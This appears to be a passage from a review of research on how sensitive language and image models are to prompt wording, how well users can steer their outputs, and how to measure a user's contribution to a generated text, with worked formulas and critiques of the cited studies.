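The experiment used 15 everyday questions about travel, personal finance, logistics, health and social planning. Each came with three values that changed the purpose, such as an income of $30,000, $50,000 or $100,000 in a question about tax. To vary the phrasing, GPT-4o-mini translated each question through two other languages and back into English, and checked that the request was still the same. The researchers kept the 50 versions that differed most out of 500. Five models answered every combination of value and phrasing 50 times at a temperature of 1, giving 7,500 answers per model for each question.

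Averaging the published results over the 15 questions gives these shares, in percent:

| Model | Purpose | Articulation | Uncertainty | Meaningful share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 8 | 5 | 86 | 61 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 12 | 5 | 83 | 70 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 33 | 6 | 61 | 84 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 22 | 8 | 70 | 75 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 25 | 8 | 67 | 75 |

(The number before the B is the model's size in billions of parameters.)

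Within both families, purpose accounted for more of the variance in the larger models' answers, but the advantage varied by question. On the tax question, purpose accounted for 93.3 percent of the variance in Llama 70B's answers and phrasing for 0.3 percent. On the question of what monthly rent would leave someone as well off as buying a house, purpose accounted for 20.0 percent and phrasing for 16.7 percent in the same model, compared with 48.7 and 3.3 percent in the much smaller Gemma 12B. The most extreme case of sensitivity to phrasing was Gemma 27B's estimate of the travel time to Sydney, where phrasing accounted for 37.9 percent of the variance and the user's home city for 1.1 percent.

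A low purpose share isn't always a fault. If all three home cities are about a day's journey from Sydney, the estimates should hardly differ. The experimenter's choice of values affects the purpose share, just as the choice of prompts affected variance shares. Three incomes within $500 of each other would have left almost no purpose variance in the tax question.

The shares also don't show how large the effects are. In the question about trucks, phrasing accounted for 4.8 percent of the variance with Llama 8B and 2.3 percent with Llama 70B, but the total variance was 3,410 for the 8B model and 2.43 for the 70B model. The standard deviation in the average answer due to phrasing was therefore about 13 trucks for the 8B model and a quarter of a truck for the 70B model.

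Two features of the design probably inflate the articulation figures. Unless the calculation corrects for it, sampling noise in each average of 50 answers accounts for about 1.7 percentage points of Llama 8B's 5 percent. Choosing the 50 most different phrasings also tends to select those whose meaning changed in translation. As a check, Kunievsky and Evans had GPT-4o-mini write prompts as a survey participant, and the results for two of the models were similar.

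Random sampling was by far the largest source of variance for most questions. Even with Llama 70B, it accounted for about ten times as much variance as phrasing did. If someone rewords such a question once and gets a different number, the difference probably came from sampling and could have appeared if they had sent the same prompt again.

### When the scoring exaggerates the effect

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, suspected that much of the reported sensitivity to wording came from how researchers mark answers. They tested seven models on six benchmarks, with 12 templates for each. A template is the fixed text around a question, such as the instructions and the answer labels.

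Many earlier studies marked answers by rigid rules. One such rule, log-likelihood scoring, treats the most probable permitted answer (such as one of the letters A to D) as the model's choice, regardless of what the model would actually write. If the model was about to write "The correct option is B", the probabilities of the four letters at the first position are weak evidence of its answer. Other rules search the reply for an expected string and mark a correct answer wrong if its form is unexpected.

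Hua and colleagues therefore also gave another language model the question, the correct answer and each reply, and had it judge whether the reply matched the correct answer in meaning. Under the rigid rule, Gemma 2's accuracy on ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, ranged from 25 to 90 percent across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. Using the judge reduced the standard deviation to half a point. It also made the ranking of four open models much more stable, raising the average correlation between rankings under different templates from 0.30 to 0.92.

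Marking by rule can work well if the rule is good enough. On the MATH benchmark, a program that recognises equivalent formulas gave almost the same stability as the judge.

Models used as judges are also sensitive to wording. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (2026), two models chose the better of two replies under two sets of instructions with the same meaning. One model chose the same reply under both sets for 8 of 10 questions, and the other for 7 of 10. But the judges in Hua and colleagues' study had the easier task of comparing a reply with a known answer, and replacing one judge model with another barely changed the results.

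People also marked a sample of the replies, and their marks closely matched the judge's. For 73 percent of the questions, the replies under all 12 templates were either all correct or all wrong. Hua and colleagues read this as evidence that templates matter little, but it also means that the choice of template decided whether the answer was right for about one question in four. On GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, the share was 48 percent. The models always took the most likely token, so sampling can explain few of these changes. As in Sadrieh's results, average accuracy can stay stable while individual answers change.

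### Errors that better scoring doesn't remove

*Brittlebench*, from researchers at Meta and two universities, tested newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.5. It splits the variance in whether answers are correct into a part due to the question, D, and a part due to changes in the prompt, P:

brittleness = P / (D + P)

Changes to the prompt accounted for roughly half of the variance in most of the open models and more than a quarter in the two commercial ones. These shares can be high even when few answers change. Suppose a model always answers 98 of 100 questions correctly and gets the other two right with half of the wordings. The total variance is 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099, and the part due to the prompt is 0.02 × 0.25 = 0.005. The brittleness, which is the prompt's share of the variance, is 51 percent, although the wording affects the answers to only 2 percent of the questions.

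The drops in accuracy are easier to interpret. For each kind of change, the following figures give the largest drop in percentage points, averaged over six multiple-choice benchmarks:

| Model | Typing and spacing errors | Added quotation marks, spaces or line breaks | Paraphrases |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 6.5 | 1.9 | 0.4 |
| GPT-5, minimal reasoning | 9.3 | 0.8 | 5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 7.5 | 6.7 | 0.9 |
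| Llama 3.1 8B | 9.4 | 21.6 | 0.0 |

Paraphrases did little harm to three of these models, which fits Hua and colleagues' findings. But GPT-4o wrote the paraphrases, and the researchers note that its tidy, standard language may have made the questions easier. Spelling and spacing errors lowered every model's accuracy. Letting Claude Opus 4.5 reason step by step reduced its average drop across three such errors only slightly, from 2.79 to 2.38 points.

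The models had to reply with the letter of an option, so some of the lost points may reflect the form of the reply rather than wrong answers. This is most plausible for the added quotation marks and line breaks. Typing errors seem less likely to affect the form, and probably did cause more wrong answers.

### Changes inside the models

Two studies from 2026 look at the numbers inside models instead of their final answers. Qin and colleagues hide different combinations of a question's words and record how the model's score for the correct answer changes. From this they calculate interactions, the effects that groups of words have together. "Green" and "hand", for example, jointly produce the meaning "beginner", which neither word has alone. If a and b are the strengths of the same interaction under two templates, the change is:

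change = |a − b| / [(|a| + |b|) / 2]

For a single interaction, this change is 0 if its effect stays the same and 2 if it reverses. The metric is the average change over the strong interactions, questions and pairs of templates.

Across 50 open models, the metric ranged from 1.268 for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to 1.752 for Mistral-7B-v0.3, even though the templates differed only in details such as capitalization and separators. A value of 1.268 would result if every effect grew or shrank by a factor of about 4.5. In the examples examined, 60 to 80 percent of the strong interactions reversed, more than doubled or fell by more than half, even when the model's answer stayed the same.

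The metric was lower for larger models, for models trained to follow instructions, and when the prompt contained a solved example. Mixture-of-experts models, which send each input through only some of their parts, were more sensitive than models that use all their parts every time.

*Understanding the Prompt Sensitivity* (Liu and Chu, 2026) compares the influence of the template and the question. Liu and Chu combined 12 templates with 500 questions from each dataset and applied an analysis of variance to the logit of the next token, the raw score that a model converts into a probability. The template explained more of the variation than the question did in nine of 11 models, all except the two smallest versions of GPT-2.

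This result is about logits, so it doesn't show that phrasing affects the model's answers more than content does. Adding the same amount to the logits of all tokens leaves every probability unchanged, so a template could shift the logit of the correct answer a great deal without making that answer any more or less likely. The largest model in the study also had only 4 billion parameters.

Liu and Chu found a possible reason for this sensitivity to wording. In the language models, the internal representations of prompts with the same meaning moved further apart from layer to layer, whereas their image classifier gradually brought pictures of the same kind closer together. When they forced the difference between two equivalent prompts to zero at one layer, the sensitivity fell. Typing errors produced larger internal differences than paraphrases, which fits the accuracy losses in *Brittlebench*.

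Neither study contradicts Hua and colleagues. Both measure scores for particular tokens, and those scores can change with the expected form of a reply even when the reply's meaning stays the same. The studies show that a stable answer, which is all a user sees, can come from quite different internal calculations.

### Where the disagreement lies

Changing only the scoring method, while keeping the model and prompts the same, shows whether scoring is responsible for a result. When Hua and colleagues did this, the largest effects on multiple-choice tests nearly disappeared. Sclar and colleagues used the same kind of scoring that Hua and colleagues replaced, so part of their 76-point difference may also come from scoring.

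If the scoring stays the same and the results still differ, the difference must come from the models or their settings. In the same test, added quotation marks and line breaks lowered Llama 3.1 8B's score by more than ten times as many points as Claude Opus 4.5's. The gap between GPT-5 and Claude on paraphrases also comes from the models or their settings, and GPT-5's minimal reasoning may explain some of it.

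Alkaeed's healthcare study tested GPT-3.5, Llama 3 and three medical models on 100 exam questions, and warns that small changes in phrasing can alter clinical advice. In one example, reordering the prompt changed the diagnosis from chronic obstructive pulmonary disease to fluid in the lungs. The overall effect was much milder than the warning suggests. With the original prompts, 98 to 99 percent of replies were valid, compared with 96 percent after vocabulary changes and 93 to 95 percent after changes to sentence structure. The medical models were no more stable than the general ones.

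The study also used embeddings to compare replies with the correct answers, and Alkaeed acknowledges that this can miss a negation or the stage of a disease. Such scoring could make a model look more stable than it is, the opposite of the error that Hua and colleagues found. The models tested are also old, so the percentages are weak evidence about current ones. In *When Protection Overrides Consequences*, the 262 rewordings caused no statistically reliable shift in how often any of four models put the living thing first. That result concerns average behaviour, so choices in single cases may still have changed.

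Even rare changes limit a user's control if nobody can tell which wording will cause them. Razavi and colleagues had Llama 3.1 predict whether a model would answer a given wording correctly, and Llama was right less than half the time on one set of trivia questions. A classifier they trained for this task reached 66 percent.

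## Testing whether users can get the output they want

Steerability tests check whether people with different goals can each get an output that meets their goal. Stable replies to reworded prompts don't prove that users are in control, because a model whose output didn't depend on the prompt at all would also give stable replies.

Success is little evidence of steerability if the model would have met the goal by default, as with the comforting quatrain about a lighthouse, so the tester has to choose the goal carefully.

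### Two reasons why a user falls short

Suppose a teacher wants a drawing of a bicycle with every part in the right place, and can't get one from an image model. There may be no prompt that would produce such a drawing, or there may be one that the teacher hasn't found. *What's Producible May Not Be Reachable* (Vafa, Bentley et al., 2025) separates these two possibilities with a short formula.

Let X be the set of all possible images and S the producible set, which contains every image that the model can generate. The function r gives each image a score for how well it meets this user's goal, and o is the image the user ends up with. Write r*(X) for the highest score of any possible image and r*(S) for the highest score of any image in the producible set. Then

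r*(X) − r(o) = [r*(X) − r*(S)] + [r*(S) − r(o)]

The left side is the user's total shortfall. On the right, the first bracket is the producibility gap and the second is the steerability gap. The equation always holds, because the right side only subtracts r*(S) and adds it again. For example, a perfect drawing might score 10, the best one the model can generate 9, and the teacher's 4. The shortfall is then 6 points, made up of a producibility gap of 1 and a steerability gap of 5.

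In practice, nobody can calculate these gaps for an ordinary request, because the tester would have to know exactly what the user wants and then search everything the model can generate for the best match. Vafa and colleagues avoid both problems by generating an image with the model and asking a person to reproduce it with the same model.

Let g be this goal image and d(g, x) its distance from another image x, as people judge it. The score is r(x) = −d(g, x), so the highest possible score is 0, and g itself achieves it. Since the model has already generated g, g is in S. Both r*(X) and r*(S) are therefore 0, which makes the producibility gap 0 and leaves

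steerability gap = 0 − r(o) = d(g, o)

If the goal is not one of the model's own outputs, the model may be unable to produce it. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems* (2024), participants tried to recreate 15 fixed target images with DALL-E 2 or DALL-E 3. A poor copy could therefore mean either that the participant wrote a poor prompt or that the model could not have come any closer.

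### Ten image models and five attempts

For each of ten image models, Vafa and colleagues generated goal images from randomly chosen captions. Participants had five attempts at writing a prompt that would reproduce a goal image, and saw each result before writing the next prompt. The study had 277 participants and 554 goal images, which gave 2,770 attempts for other people to rate.

The raters called 60 percent of the images unsatisfactory substitutes for the goal. They would have been "very unsatisfied" with 27 percent and "very satisfied" with 10 percent. Photon-flash did best and DALL-E 2 did worst, but most models performed similarly.

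Further attempts helped only a little. Raters found the fifth image closer to the goal than the first in 62 percent of cases, where 50 percent would mean no improvement. The figure ranged from 51 percent for SD3-large to 74 percent for Photon-flash. On DreamSim, an automatic measure of how similar two images look to people, the average for the eight non-DALL-E models rose from 0.639 on the first attempt to 0.695 on the fifth.

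To see whether vague prompts were to blame, raters also judged whether each prompt better described the goal image or the image the model had generated from it. They chose the goal image for 54 percent of first prompts and 62 percent of last prompts. Vafa and colleagues conclude that the models often fail to produce what people describe. But raters would choose the goal image about 50 percent of the time even if a model followed every prompt perfectly, because both images would fit the prompt equally well. The 54 percent is therefore weak evidence against the models, and the 62 percent is somewhat stronger.

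Participants' best attempts scored 23 percent higher on DreamSim than their first ones, but some of that gain could be luck. To find out how much, the researchers had GPT-4o write variations of 100 participants' first prompts without giving it the goal image or any results. The best of four variations achieved 52 percent of the participants' improvement, and the best of twenty achieved 87 percent.

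These comparisons use the best attempt, chosen afterwards, and the best of several random tries will usually beat the first even if nobody has learned anything. GPT-4o's instructions also called for more detailed descriptions, so some of its gain may have come from the added detail. Still, a user who generates twenty images and keeps the closest one gets nearer to the goal, and so has some control over the result without understanding how the model responds to prompts.

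Part of the remaining distance comes from sampling. An image model starts from random noise, which depends on a number called the seed, and participants didn't know the seed of the goal image. Even the original caption would therefore have given them a different picture. Letting participants pick seeds made no significant difference, presumably because they couldn't know which seed to pick. When the researchers restricted one model to the seed of the goal image, participants' results came closer. But the restricted model was worse at matching images from other models, so its producibility had fallen.

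### Reproducing a headline

The smaller text study used five language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Its 62 participants saw a news headline and a model's rewrite of it, then had five attempts to get the model to produce the same rewrite. They could use words from the original headline, but not words that appeared only in the rewrite.

Raters were very satisfied with 18 percent of the results. They judged the last headline closer to the goal than the first in 47 percent of cases, with a standard error of 3 points, so there was no sign of improvement. One goal was "Progeny of 'Sopranos' Icon: A Critical Analysis of Michael Gandolfini's Artistic Evolution". A participant's first prompt asked for the tone of a sceptical scientific article, and the resulting headline already contained "Artistic Evolution" and "A Critical Examination". After four rounds of added instructions,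 the headline no longer contained either phrase, although it now included the son's first name.

The ban on words from the goal makes this task harder than most real ones. Someone who knows the exact words can tell a language model to output them, so without the ban every participant could have succeeded at once. The test measures how well people can steer a model by describing what they want when they would recognise the right text but can't write it themselves. Its low scores don't apply to a user who pastes in a draft and asks for corrections.

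### Choosing pictures instead of rewriting prompts

The steerability gap also depends on what the user can do besides typing. Vafa and colleagues compared ordinary prompting with what they call image steering in a study of 500 people, using an older model, Stable Diffusion 1.4. In image steering, the user writes only the first prompt. Each round after that, the program shows two variations of the current image, and the user picks one or keeps what they have.

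One version of the program also learned how different the variations should be in each round. It practised in 60,000 simulated sessions, in which an artificial user always chose the image most similar to the goal. Two sets of goal images, one from general captions and one of geometric tile patterns, gave these changes in DreamSim similarity between the first and last image:

| Method | General images: average gain | General images: share improved | Tile patterns: average gain | Tile patterns: share improved |
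|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the prompt | 0.025 | 54.7% | 0.029 | 56.2% |
| Choosing variations | 0.040 | 62.0% | 0.053 | 66.8% |
| Choosing variations, learned step sizes | 0.053 | 74.2% | 0.072 | 70.7% |

The average gain from choosing between variations was more than twice the gain from rewriting prompts. Part of the difference may come from the rules, which counted the last image rather than the best. Users choosing between variations could keep a good image when the suggestions were worse, but a new prompt always replaced the previous image.

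The result also shows that control is different from how much a user contributes. In image steering, the program proposes every change and the user only chooses, so users get closer to what they want while specifying less of it. Other interfaces fall between the two methods. For example, *DimSteer* (2026) gives writers sliders for style features that the software found automatically.

### Splitting the error into miscalibration and side effects

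A single distance doesn't show what went wrong. *A Course Correction in Steerability Evaluation* (Chang, Schnabel and colleagues, 2025) breaks the distance down for texts. The reproduction test draws its goals from the model's own output, so it favours results that the model produces often. To avoid this, the paper spreads its goals evenly over the possible combinations, so that making a text more formal but shorter, which people rarely request, counts as much as making it more formal and longer.

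They measure four features with fixed formulas: reading difficulty, formality, variety of vocabulary and length. Each feature has a scale from 0 to 1, so every text becomes a point with four coordinates. Let s be the source text that the user wants rewritten, g the goal and z the model's rewrite. The vertical bars stand for the length of an arrow between two points:

steering error = |g − z|

miscalibration = |part of (g − z) along the requested direction| / |g − s|

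side effects = |part of (g − z) at right angles to it| / |z − s|

The requested direction is the one from s to g. Miscalibration is how far the model overshot or undershot in this direction, as a fraction of the requested change. Orthogonality, Chang and colleagues' term for side effects, is the fraction of the actual change that was perpendicular to the requested direction. For all three measures, 0 is best.

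Suppose a museum has a leaflet for children and wants a version for adults in the same chatty tone. We score each text on only two features, reading difficulty and formality. The leaflet scores 0.3 on both, and the museum wants a difficulty of 0.7 and a formality of 0.3. The model returns a text with a difficulty of 0.6 and a formality of 0.7.

- The rewrite misses the goal by 0.1 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, so the steering error is √(0.1² + 0.4²) = 0.41.
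- The museum requested an increase of 0.4 in difficulty and got 0.3, so the miscalibration is 0.1/0.4 = 0.25.
- The rewrite moved 0.3 in difficulty and 0.4 in formality, a total distance of 0.5. The sideways part is 0.4, so the side effects are 0.4/0.5 = 0.8.

The model did most of what the museum asked for, but it changed the tone even more than the difficulty.

The name "side effects" can be misleading when a request names several features, because the formula also counts a wrong balance between the requested changes as a side effect. Suppose the museum asks for an increase of 0.4 in both difficulty and formality, and the model raises difficulty by 0.4 but leaves formality unchanged. The miscalibration is 0.5 and the side effects are 0.71, even though nothing the museum wanted to keep has changed.

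### How well models hit a target in several features

The main test used 64 source texts, including news articles, Reddit posts and passages connected with novels. Each text had 32 goals, and each goal was to change three of the four features and leave the fourth alone. A program turned the goals into prompts, adding "slightly" for small changes and "much" for large ones.

Llama 3.3 70B had a median steering error of 0.452, compared with 0.770 for picking random levels of each feature. GPT-4.1 did slightly better, at 0.429. Larger models were better at making changes of the right size, with median miscalibration falling from 0.667 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.455 for the 70B version. Side effects barely improved, and the lowest median for any model was 0.718. Each request named three features, so some of that figure must come from changing them in the wrong proportions.

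Some combinations of features were harder to produce than others because the models tended to change certain features together. When asked only to make a text harder to read, Llama 3.3 70B usually made it more formal too, as in the museum's case, although the formulas for the two features allow them to vary separately. Its median steering error was 0.404 when a prompt asked for reading difficulty and formality to move in the same direction, and 0.535 when it asked for opposite directions.

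Better prompts solved only part of the problem. For Llama 3.1 8B, the researchers dropped the instruction to leave everything else unchanged and added advice on how to make each change. Median miscalibration fell to 0.444, but side effects remained high. Generating several rewrites and keeping the one closest to the goal worked better. With four tries, the 8B model reached a median error of 0.404, lower than any model in the study achieved with a single try. Good rewrites were in its producible set, so at least part of the shortfall was a steerability gap. But doubling the number of tries never lowered the median error by more than 0.031, so a user would have to read many versions to get much closer to the goal.

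Chang and colleagues also trained the 8B model to reduce the steering error, in a simpler test that covered only reading difficulty and formality. The average error fell from 0.300 to 0.119, well below the 0.210 that the untrained model achieved with 128 tries. Average side effects rose slightly, from 0.147 to 0.160. Training the model only to reduce side effects cut them to 0.025, but it raised miscalibration from 0.986 to 1.463.

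A model that returns the source text unchanged has a miscalibration of exactly 1 and no side effects. The untrained model did this in 135 of 1,024 cases. An evaluation that measured only side effects would have scored these unchanged outputs as perfect.

### A conversation as a controlled process

Both approaches so far start with a goal and measure how far the output falls from it. Engineers who design autopilots or chemical plants first ask which states the operator can bring the system to at all. Control theory, the mathematics of steering systems through feedback, has precise terms for this, and several research groups have applied them to conversations.

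Cheng, Amo Alonso and colleagues (2026), in *GenCtrl*, from Apple and two universities, describe a dialogue as follows. It begins with an opening text x₀. The user sends inputs u₀, u₁ and so on, and after each one the model returns an output:

xₜ = φ(x₀, …, xₜ₋₁; u₀, …, uₜ₋₁)

Here φ is the model, which the method treats as a black box. A measurement turns each output into a value yₜ, such as its length or formality. The reachable set for an opening x₀ contains every value that some sequence of permitted inputs can produce by turn t. The controllable set contains the values reachable from every opening. If a user can get a very informal text after "Hello" but not after a paragraph of legal prose, that level of formality is reachable from the first opening but not controllable.

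The result also depends on how likely the desired output has to be. With ordinary sampling, a language model could produce almost any text by luck, but no user could rely on that. In *Taming AI Bots*, an early theoretical paper, Soatto, Tabuada and colleagues (2023) therefore distinguish reaching a meaning with some small probability from reaching it almost certainly, and call only the second controllability. They conclude that a skilled user could steer a well-trained chatbot to any meaning, given enough time and memory. Their argument is mostly deductive, and they set no practical limit on the choice of prompts.

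### Estimating the reachable set from samples

*GenCtrl* replaces "any prompt" with a fixed supply of prompts and estimates the sets by trying them:

1. Choose a measurement and divide its range into N bins, such as ten levels of formality.
2. Choose which inputs the user may send, and how often each occurs.
3. From one opening, run m dialogues with randomly drawn inputs and record which bins the outputs fall into. These bins are the estimated reachable set.
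4. Repeat this from k random openings and keep only the bins reached from all of them. These are the estimated controllable set.

The number of dialogues follows from a short calculation. If a bin has a probability of at least p in each dialogue, the chance of missing it m times in a row is at most (1 − p)ᵐ. The chance of missing at least one of N such bins is at most N(1 − p)ᵐ. To keep this below a chosen risk δ, the tester needs

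m ≥ ln(δ/N) / ln(1 − p)

and at least N dialogues in any case. With ten bins and p and δ both at 0.05, m is 104. Cheng and colleagues checked this by estimating the reachable set of Gemma3-4B, a small Google model, 200 times. The estimates met the guarantee with 104 dialogues, and about 40 would have been enough.

A similar argument gives the number of openings needed. *GenCtrl* counts a value as controllable if at least 90 percent of openings can reach it. A value that falls short of this will be reachable from all of k random openings with a probability below 0.9ᵏ, which is about 0.002 for 60 openings. Each opening adds its own risk of error, so each needs more dialogues than before. At the paper's settings, the combination that needs the fewest dialogues is about 60 openings with 200 dialogues each, or roughly 12,000 in total.

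The guarantee requires no assumptions about how the model works, but calling an empty bin "unreachable" means only that the tester can be 95 percent confident that the chosen prompts reach it less than 5 percent of the time. Another prompt, or a sixth turn, might reach it easily. Testing several features at once can also require far more samples, because the number of bins multiplies. Ten levels for each of four features would make 10,000 combinations.

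### What *GenCtrl* found

In the main experiment, a simulated user asked for a story with a certain percentage of formality and had five turns to get it. After each miss, the user stated the requested percentage and the percentage a scoring program had given the story. Cheng and colleagues tested SmolLM3-3B, Qwen3-4B and Gemma3-4B, once with a plain request and once with five sample sentences of known formality.

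With the plain request, none of the three models had the whole range in its controllable set after five turns, and all leaned towards formal language. The plain request didn't show what this program would score as 25 percent formal, so matching a requested score was partly guesswork. When the five sample sentences supplied the scale, Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-4B covered the whole range by the fifth turn, but SmolLM3-3B still did not.

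Gemma3-4B had full coverage, meaning it could produce every level of formality, but it often did not return the level requested. To get a particular level, a user would have to find out which request produces it, and that might be a request for a different level. Qwen3-4B was more accurate, with a median error of 0.09 on a scale from 0 to 1.

Feedback helped less than one might expect, and corrections often overshot. In one dialogue, Qwen3-4B had to write a text that scored 25.65 percent for formality. Its first sentence, about being tired of the weather, scored 12.27 percent, and a rewrite about being fed up with the rain scored 25.24. When the target was 96.31 percent, the first text scored 99.72. The model was told each time that its text was too formal, but it produced "Kindly proceed to the designated location at once" and then minor variations of it, all scoring above 99.6.

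The other tasks had simple, checkable goals, and the results varied widely:

- For sentences with a given average word length, from 2 to 10 letters, the controllable set covered 61 percent of the range for Gemma3-4B, 18 percent for SmolLM3-3B and 7 percent for Qwen3-4B. Qwen often fell back on stock sentences such as the one about the quick brown fox.
- For strings of one to ten characters, Gemma3-4B had the best coverage, at 80 percent.
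- For odd or even numbers, Qwen3-4B was perfect. SmolLM3-3B usually gave the right kind of number, but too many openings led to failures for it to count as controllable. The paper contradicts itself on Gemma3-4B, with strong results in the main text and a failure to cover both kinds in the appendix.
- For pictures with 0 to 20 objects, the best image model, FLUX-s, had a median error of 3.52 objects. Image models also tended to put an object in the centre when the prompt named a corner.

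Colour saturation was the clearest case of a property that models could vary but users could not control. FLUX-s and another image model, SDXL, produced images at every level of saturation, but the correlation between the requested and produced levels was below 0.1, so a user who wanted a pale image could get one only by trying repeatedly.

Among Qwen models from 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, larger models covered more of the formality range. Accuracy improved with size mostly among the smallest models, and even the 14B model missed the requested formality by about 0.25 on average, compared with 0.33 if the results had no connection to the requests.

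These results show how much smaller the set of outputs a user can get can be when the user has one way of asking and five turns. They don't refute Soatto and colleagues, who allow the user any prompt and any amount of time.

### Newer work in 2026

*GenCtrl* and the other tests described here measure what people can do by prompting. Developers can also edit a model's internal numbers while it runs, but Ong, Sim and colleagues (2026) found in *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* that this method has side effects.

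Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Controllable Are Large Language Models?*, gave models instructions at three levels of specificity. The most general named a trait to express, such as autonomy. The next added a manner of expressing it, and the most specific required a particular word, such as "self-authored". GPT-4.1-mini then graded each reply from 0 to 4 on how well it followed the instruction.

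For goals about personality, instructing Llama 3.1 8B raised its average grade from 0.38 to 2.07 at the general level and from 0.05 to 3.00 at the most specific level. Without an instruction, some replies already expressed the general trait, but the model almost never used the words required at the most specific level, so the instruction accounted for nearly all of their use. On the other two models in the study, prompting worked about as well for specific goals as for general ones.

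Amo Alonso and Pavone (2026), in *Controllable AI*, describe dialogue as the outermost of four nested processes. The others are the steps that produce a reply, the layers of calculation within each step, and the mixing of information between tokens. They propose automatic controllers that monitor these processes and correct the model while it generates. Such controllers could make outputs more predictable, but they would steer towards whatever target their owner sets, and the owner may be the provider rather than the user.

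### What a steerability score depends on

A steerability score needs to be reported with a measure of the model's range, because a model that can produce only one picture would have perfect steerability. Every goal image drawn from it would be that picture, so every participant would reproduce it on the first attempt. But the producibility gap would be large for anyone who wanted a different picture. The model restricted to one seed was a mild version of this, and the model that returned texts unchanged scored well on side effects for a similar reason.

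The score also depends on the user. Vafa and colleagues tested people from an online survey platform, in sessions with a median length of 9 to 15 minutes. A professional illustrator who had used one model for a year might come much closer to the goal, which would shrink the gap without any change in the model. In *Prompt Adaptation as a Dynamic Complement in Generative AI Systems*, GPT-4V, a model that can read images, wrote a prompt for each target as a comparison. Using the same prompt-writer for every target helps to separate hard targets from unskilled participants.

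Chang et al. and Cheng et al. had programs write the prompts, which removed differences in skill. Their results are easy to repeat, but they describe a user who types "slightly more formal" or a percentage. Real users can also give an example, explain the purpose or edit the text themselves.

Fixed goals are another simplification, because people often discover what they want by looking at what they get. They may be happy with a picture far from their first idea. *DimSteer* studied 16 people to learn, among other things, whether its sliders bring up features that users wanted but had not thought to mention. A test with a fixed target would count any such discovery as an error.

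Finally, newer models have replaced the ones in these studies. The ten image models that Vafa and colleagues tested date from early 2025 or before. *UX Roundup for July 13, 2026* (Nielsen, 2026) reported the launch of Meta's Muse Image and an upgrade of ByteDance's image model to Seedream 5 Pro. The language models in these studies are also old, and those in *GenCtrl* were small even when they were new.

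People's requests have changed along with the models. *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks* (Ge, 2026) collected over 35,000 prompts from posts about GPT-4o's image generator. The prompts include tasks that older benchmarks didn't contain, such as translating the label on a product and making a receipt that adds up to a given total. A receipt's total is either right or wrong, so a test with such goals wouldn't need raters to judge similarity.

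## Calculating the user's share of one finished text

Steerability tests need a goal and several attempts, but a lecturer judging an essay has only one finished text and, at best, the prompt that led to it. Xie and colleagues designed their human contribution ratio, which is based on surprisal, for such cases.

### Surprisal

Surprisal is minus the logarithm of a probability, and it is measured in bits when the logarithm is base 2. An event with a probability of one half has a surprisal of 1 bit, one with a probability of one eighth has 3 bits, and one with a probability of 1 in 1,000 has about 10. An event that is certain to happen has a surprisal of 0. As *Extending Minimal Pairs with Ordinal Surprisal Curves and Entropy Across Applied Domains* (2026) points out, the term does not refer to a feeling.

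A text y with a prompt x has two surprisals:

I(y) = −log₂ p(y)

I(y | x) = −log₂ p(y | x)

Here p(y) is the probability that the model produces the text with no prompt. Because logarithms turn products into sums, the surprisal of a text is the sum of the surprisals of its tokens. The 100-token poem mentioned earlier, which has a probability of 1 in 2¹⁰⁰, has a surprisal of 100 bits.

A program feeds the finished text to the model, once with the prompt in front and once without, and records the probability the model gives each token in the text. The model doesn't have to write the text again. As Pass (2026) notes in *The Value of a Prompt*, a text of n tokens requires 2(n + 1) probabilities, because the token that marks the end counts too.

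### The human contribution ratio

The ratio is the fraction of the surprisal that disappears when the model has the prompt:

ratio = [I(y) − I(y | x)] / I(y)

Suppose a text has a surprisal of 300 bits without a prompt. If a short prompt lowers this to 210 bits, the ratio is 90/300, or 30 percent. If the prompt contains a full draft and lowers the surprisal to 30 bits, the ratio is 270/300, or 90 percent.

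The numerator is informative by itself. A reduction of 90 bits means the prompt made this exact text 2⁹⁰ (about 10²⁷) times as likely. Pass uses the reduction in bits, undivided, as the value of a prompt for a model that answers without reasoning first. Bits and percentages can rank two users differently. A caption that falls from 40 bits to 8 has a ratio of 80 percent, but its prompt supplied only 32 bits, compared with 90 for the short prompt above.

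The ratio can also be negative. If a user asks for a gloomy poem and gets a cheerful one because of a hidden system prompt, the request may have made that poem less likely. If the request raised the poem's total from 300 to 330 bits, the ratio would be −10 percent.

Xie and colleagues call the numerator mutual information, but that term normally refers to an average over many pairs of prompts and outputs. *PromptNCE* (2026) calls the value for a single pair pointwise mutual information. ResQu, a measure of human responsibility in work with automated systems, is based on averages, whereas a value for one text depends partly on chance in sampling. If the model samples an unlikely word that adds 10 bits both with and without the prompt, the ratio in the first example falls from 30 to 29 percent, although the user did nothing differently.

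### What the tests found

Xie and colleagues collected 2,000 each of news articles, poems, scientific paper abstracts and patent abstracts. Language models then wrote new versions from inputs that contained less and less of the original. These inputs were the whole text with a request to polish it, a summary, a title and, except for poems, a subject of a few words. Each input produced five outputs.

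As with poems, smaller inputs scored lower for the other three kinds of text in both open models whose results the paper plots, Llama 3 and Mixtral. The same type of input scored differently for different kinds of text. A summary averaged 68 words for a 134-word paper abstract but 78 words for a 533-word news article, so the model supplied much more of the news article.

Three annotators also judged which of the two involved more human contribution in 1,500 pairs of inputs and outputs. The ratio matched their judgments in 95.93 percent of the pairs. However, the researchers chose only pairs whose ratios differed by more than 0.1, which makes this result less impressive. This excluded the close cases, where a lecturer would most need help. Many of the remaining comparisons were probably easy, such as one between a full draft and a bare title.

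Agreement about the order doesn't show that the percentages are right, either. Xie and colleagues also applied the ratio to real conversations between people and chatbots, and two of the examples scored 92.86 and 16.14 percent. They acknowledge that no established method gives a true value to compare the percentages with, so nobody can check whether the second user's real share was 16 percent or 40.

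In *Likelihood Is Not Authorship*, Amin, Lu and Yin (2026) repeated part of the test on 30 news articles with Llama 3.1 8B. The average ratio was 85 percent for polishing, 71 percent for a summary, 54 percent for a title and 49 percent for a subject. The four scores were in the expected order for 23 articles. For the other seven, a smaller input scored at least as high as a larger one.

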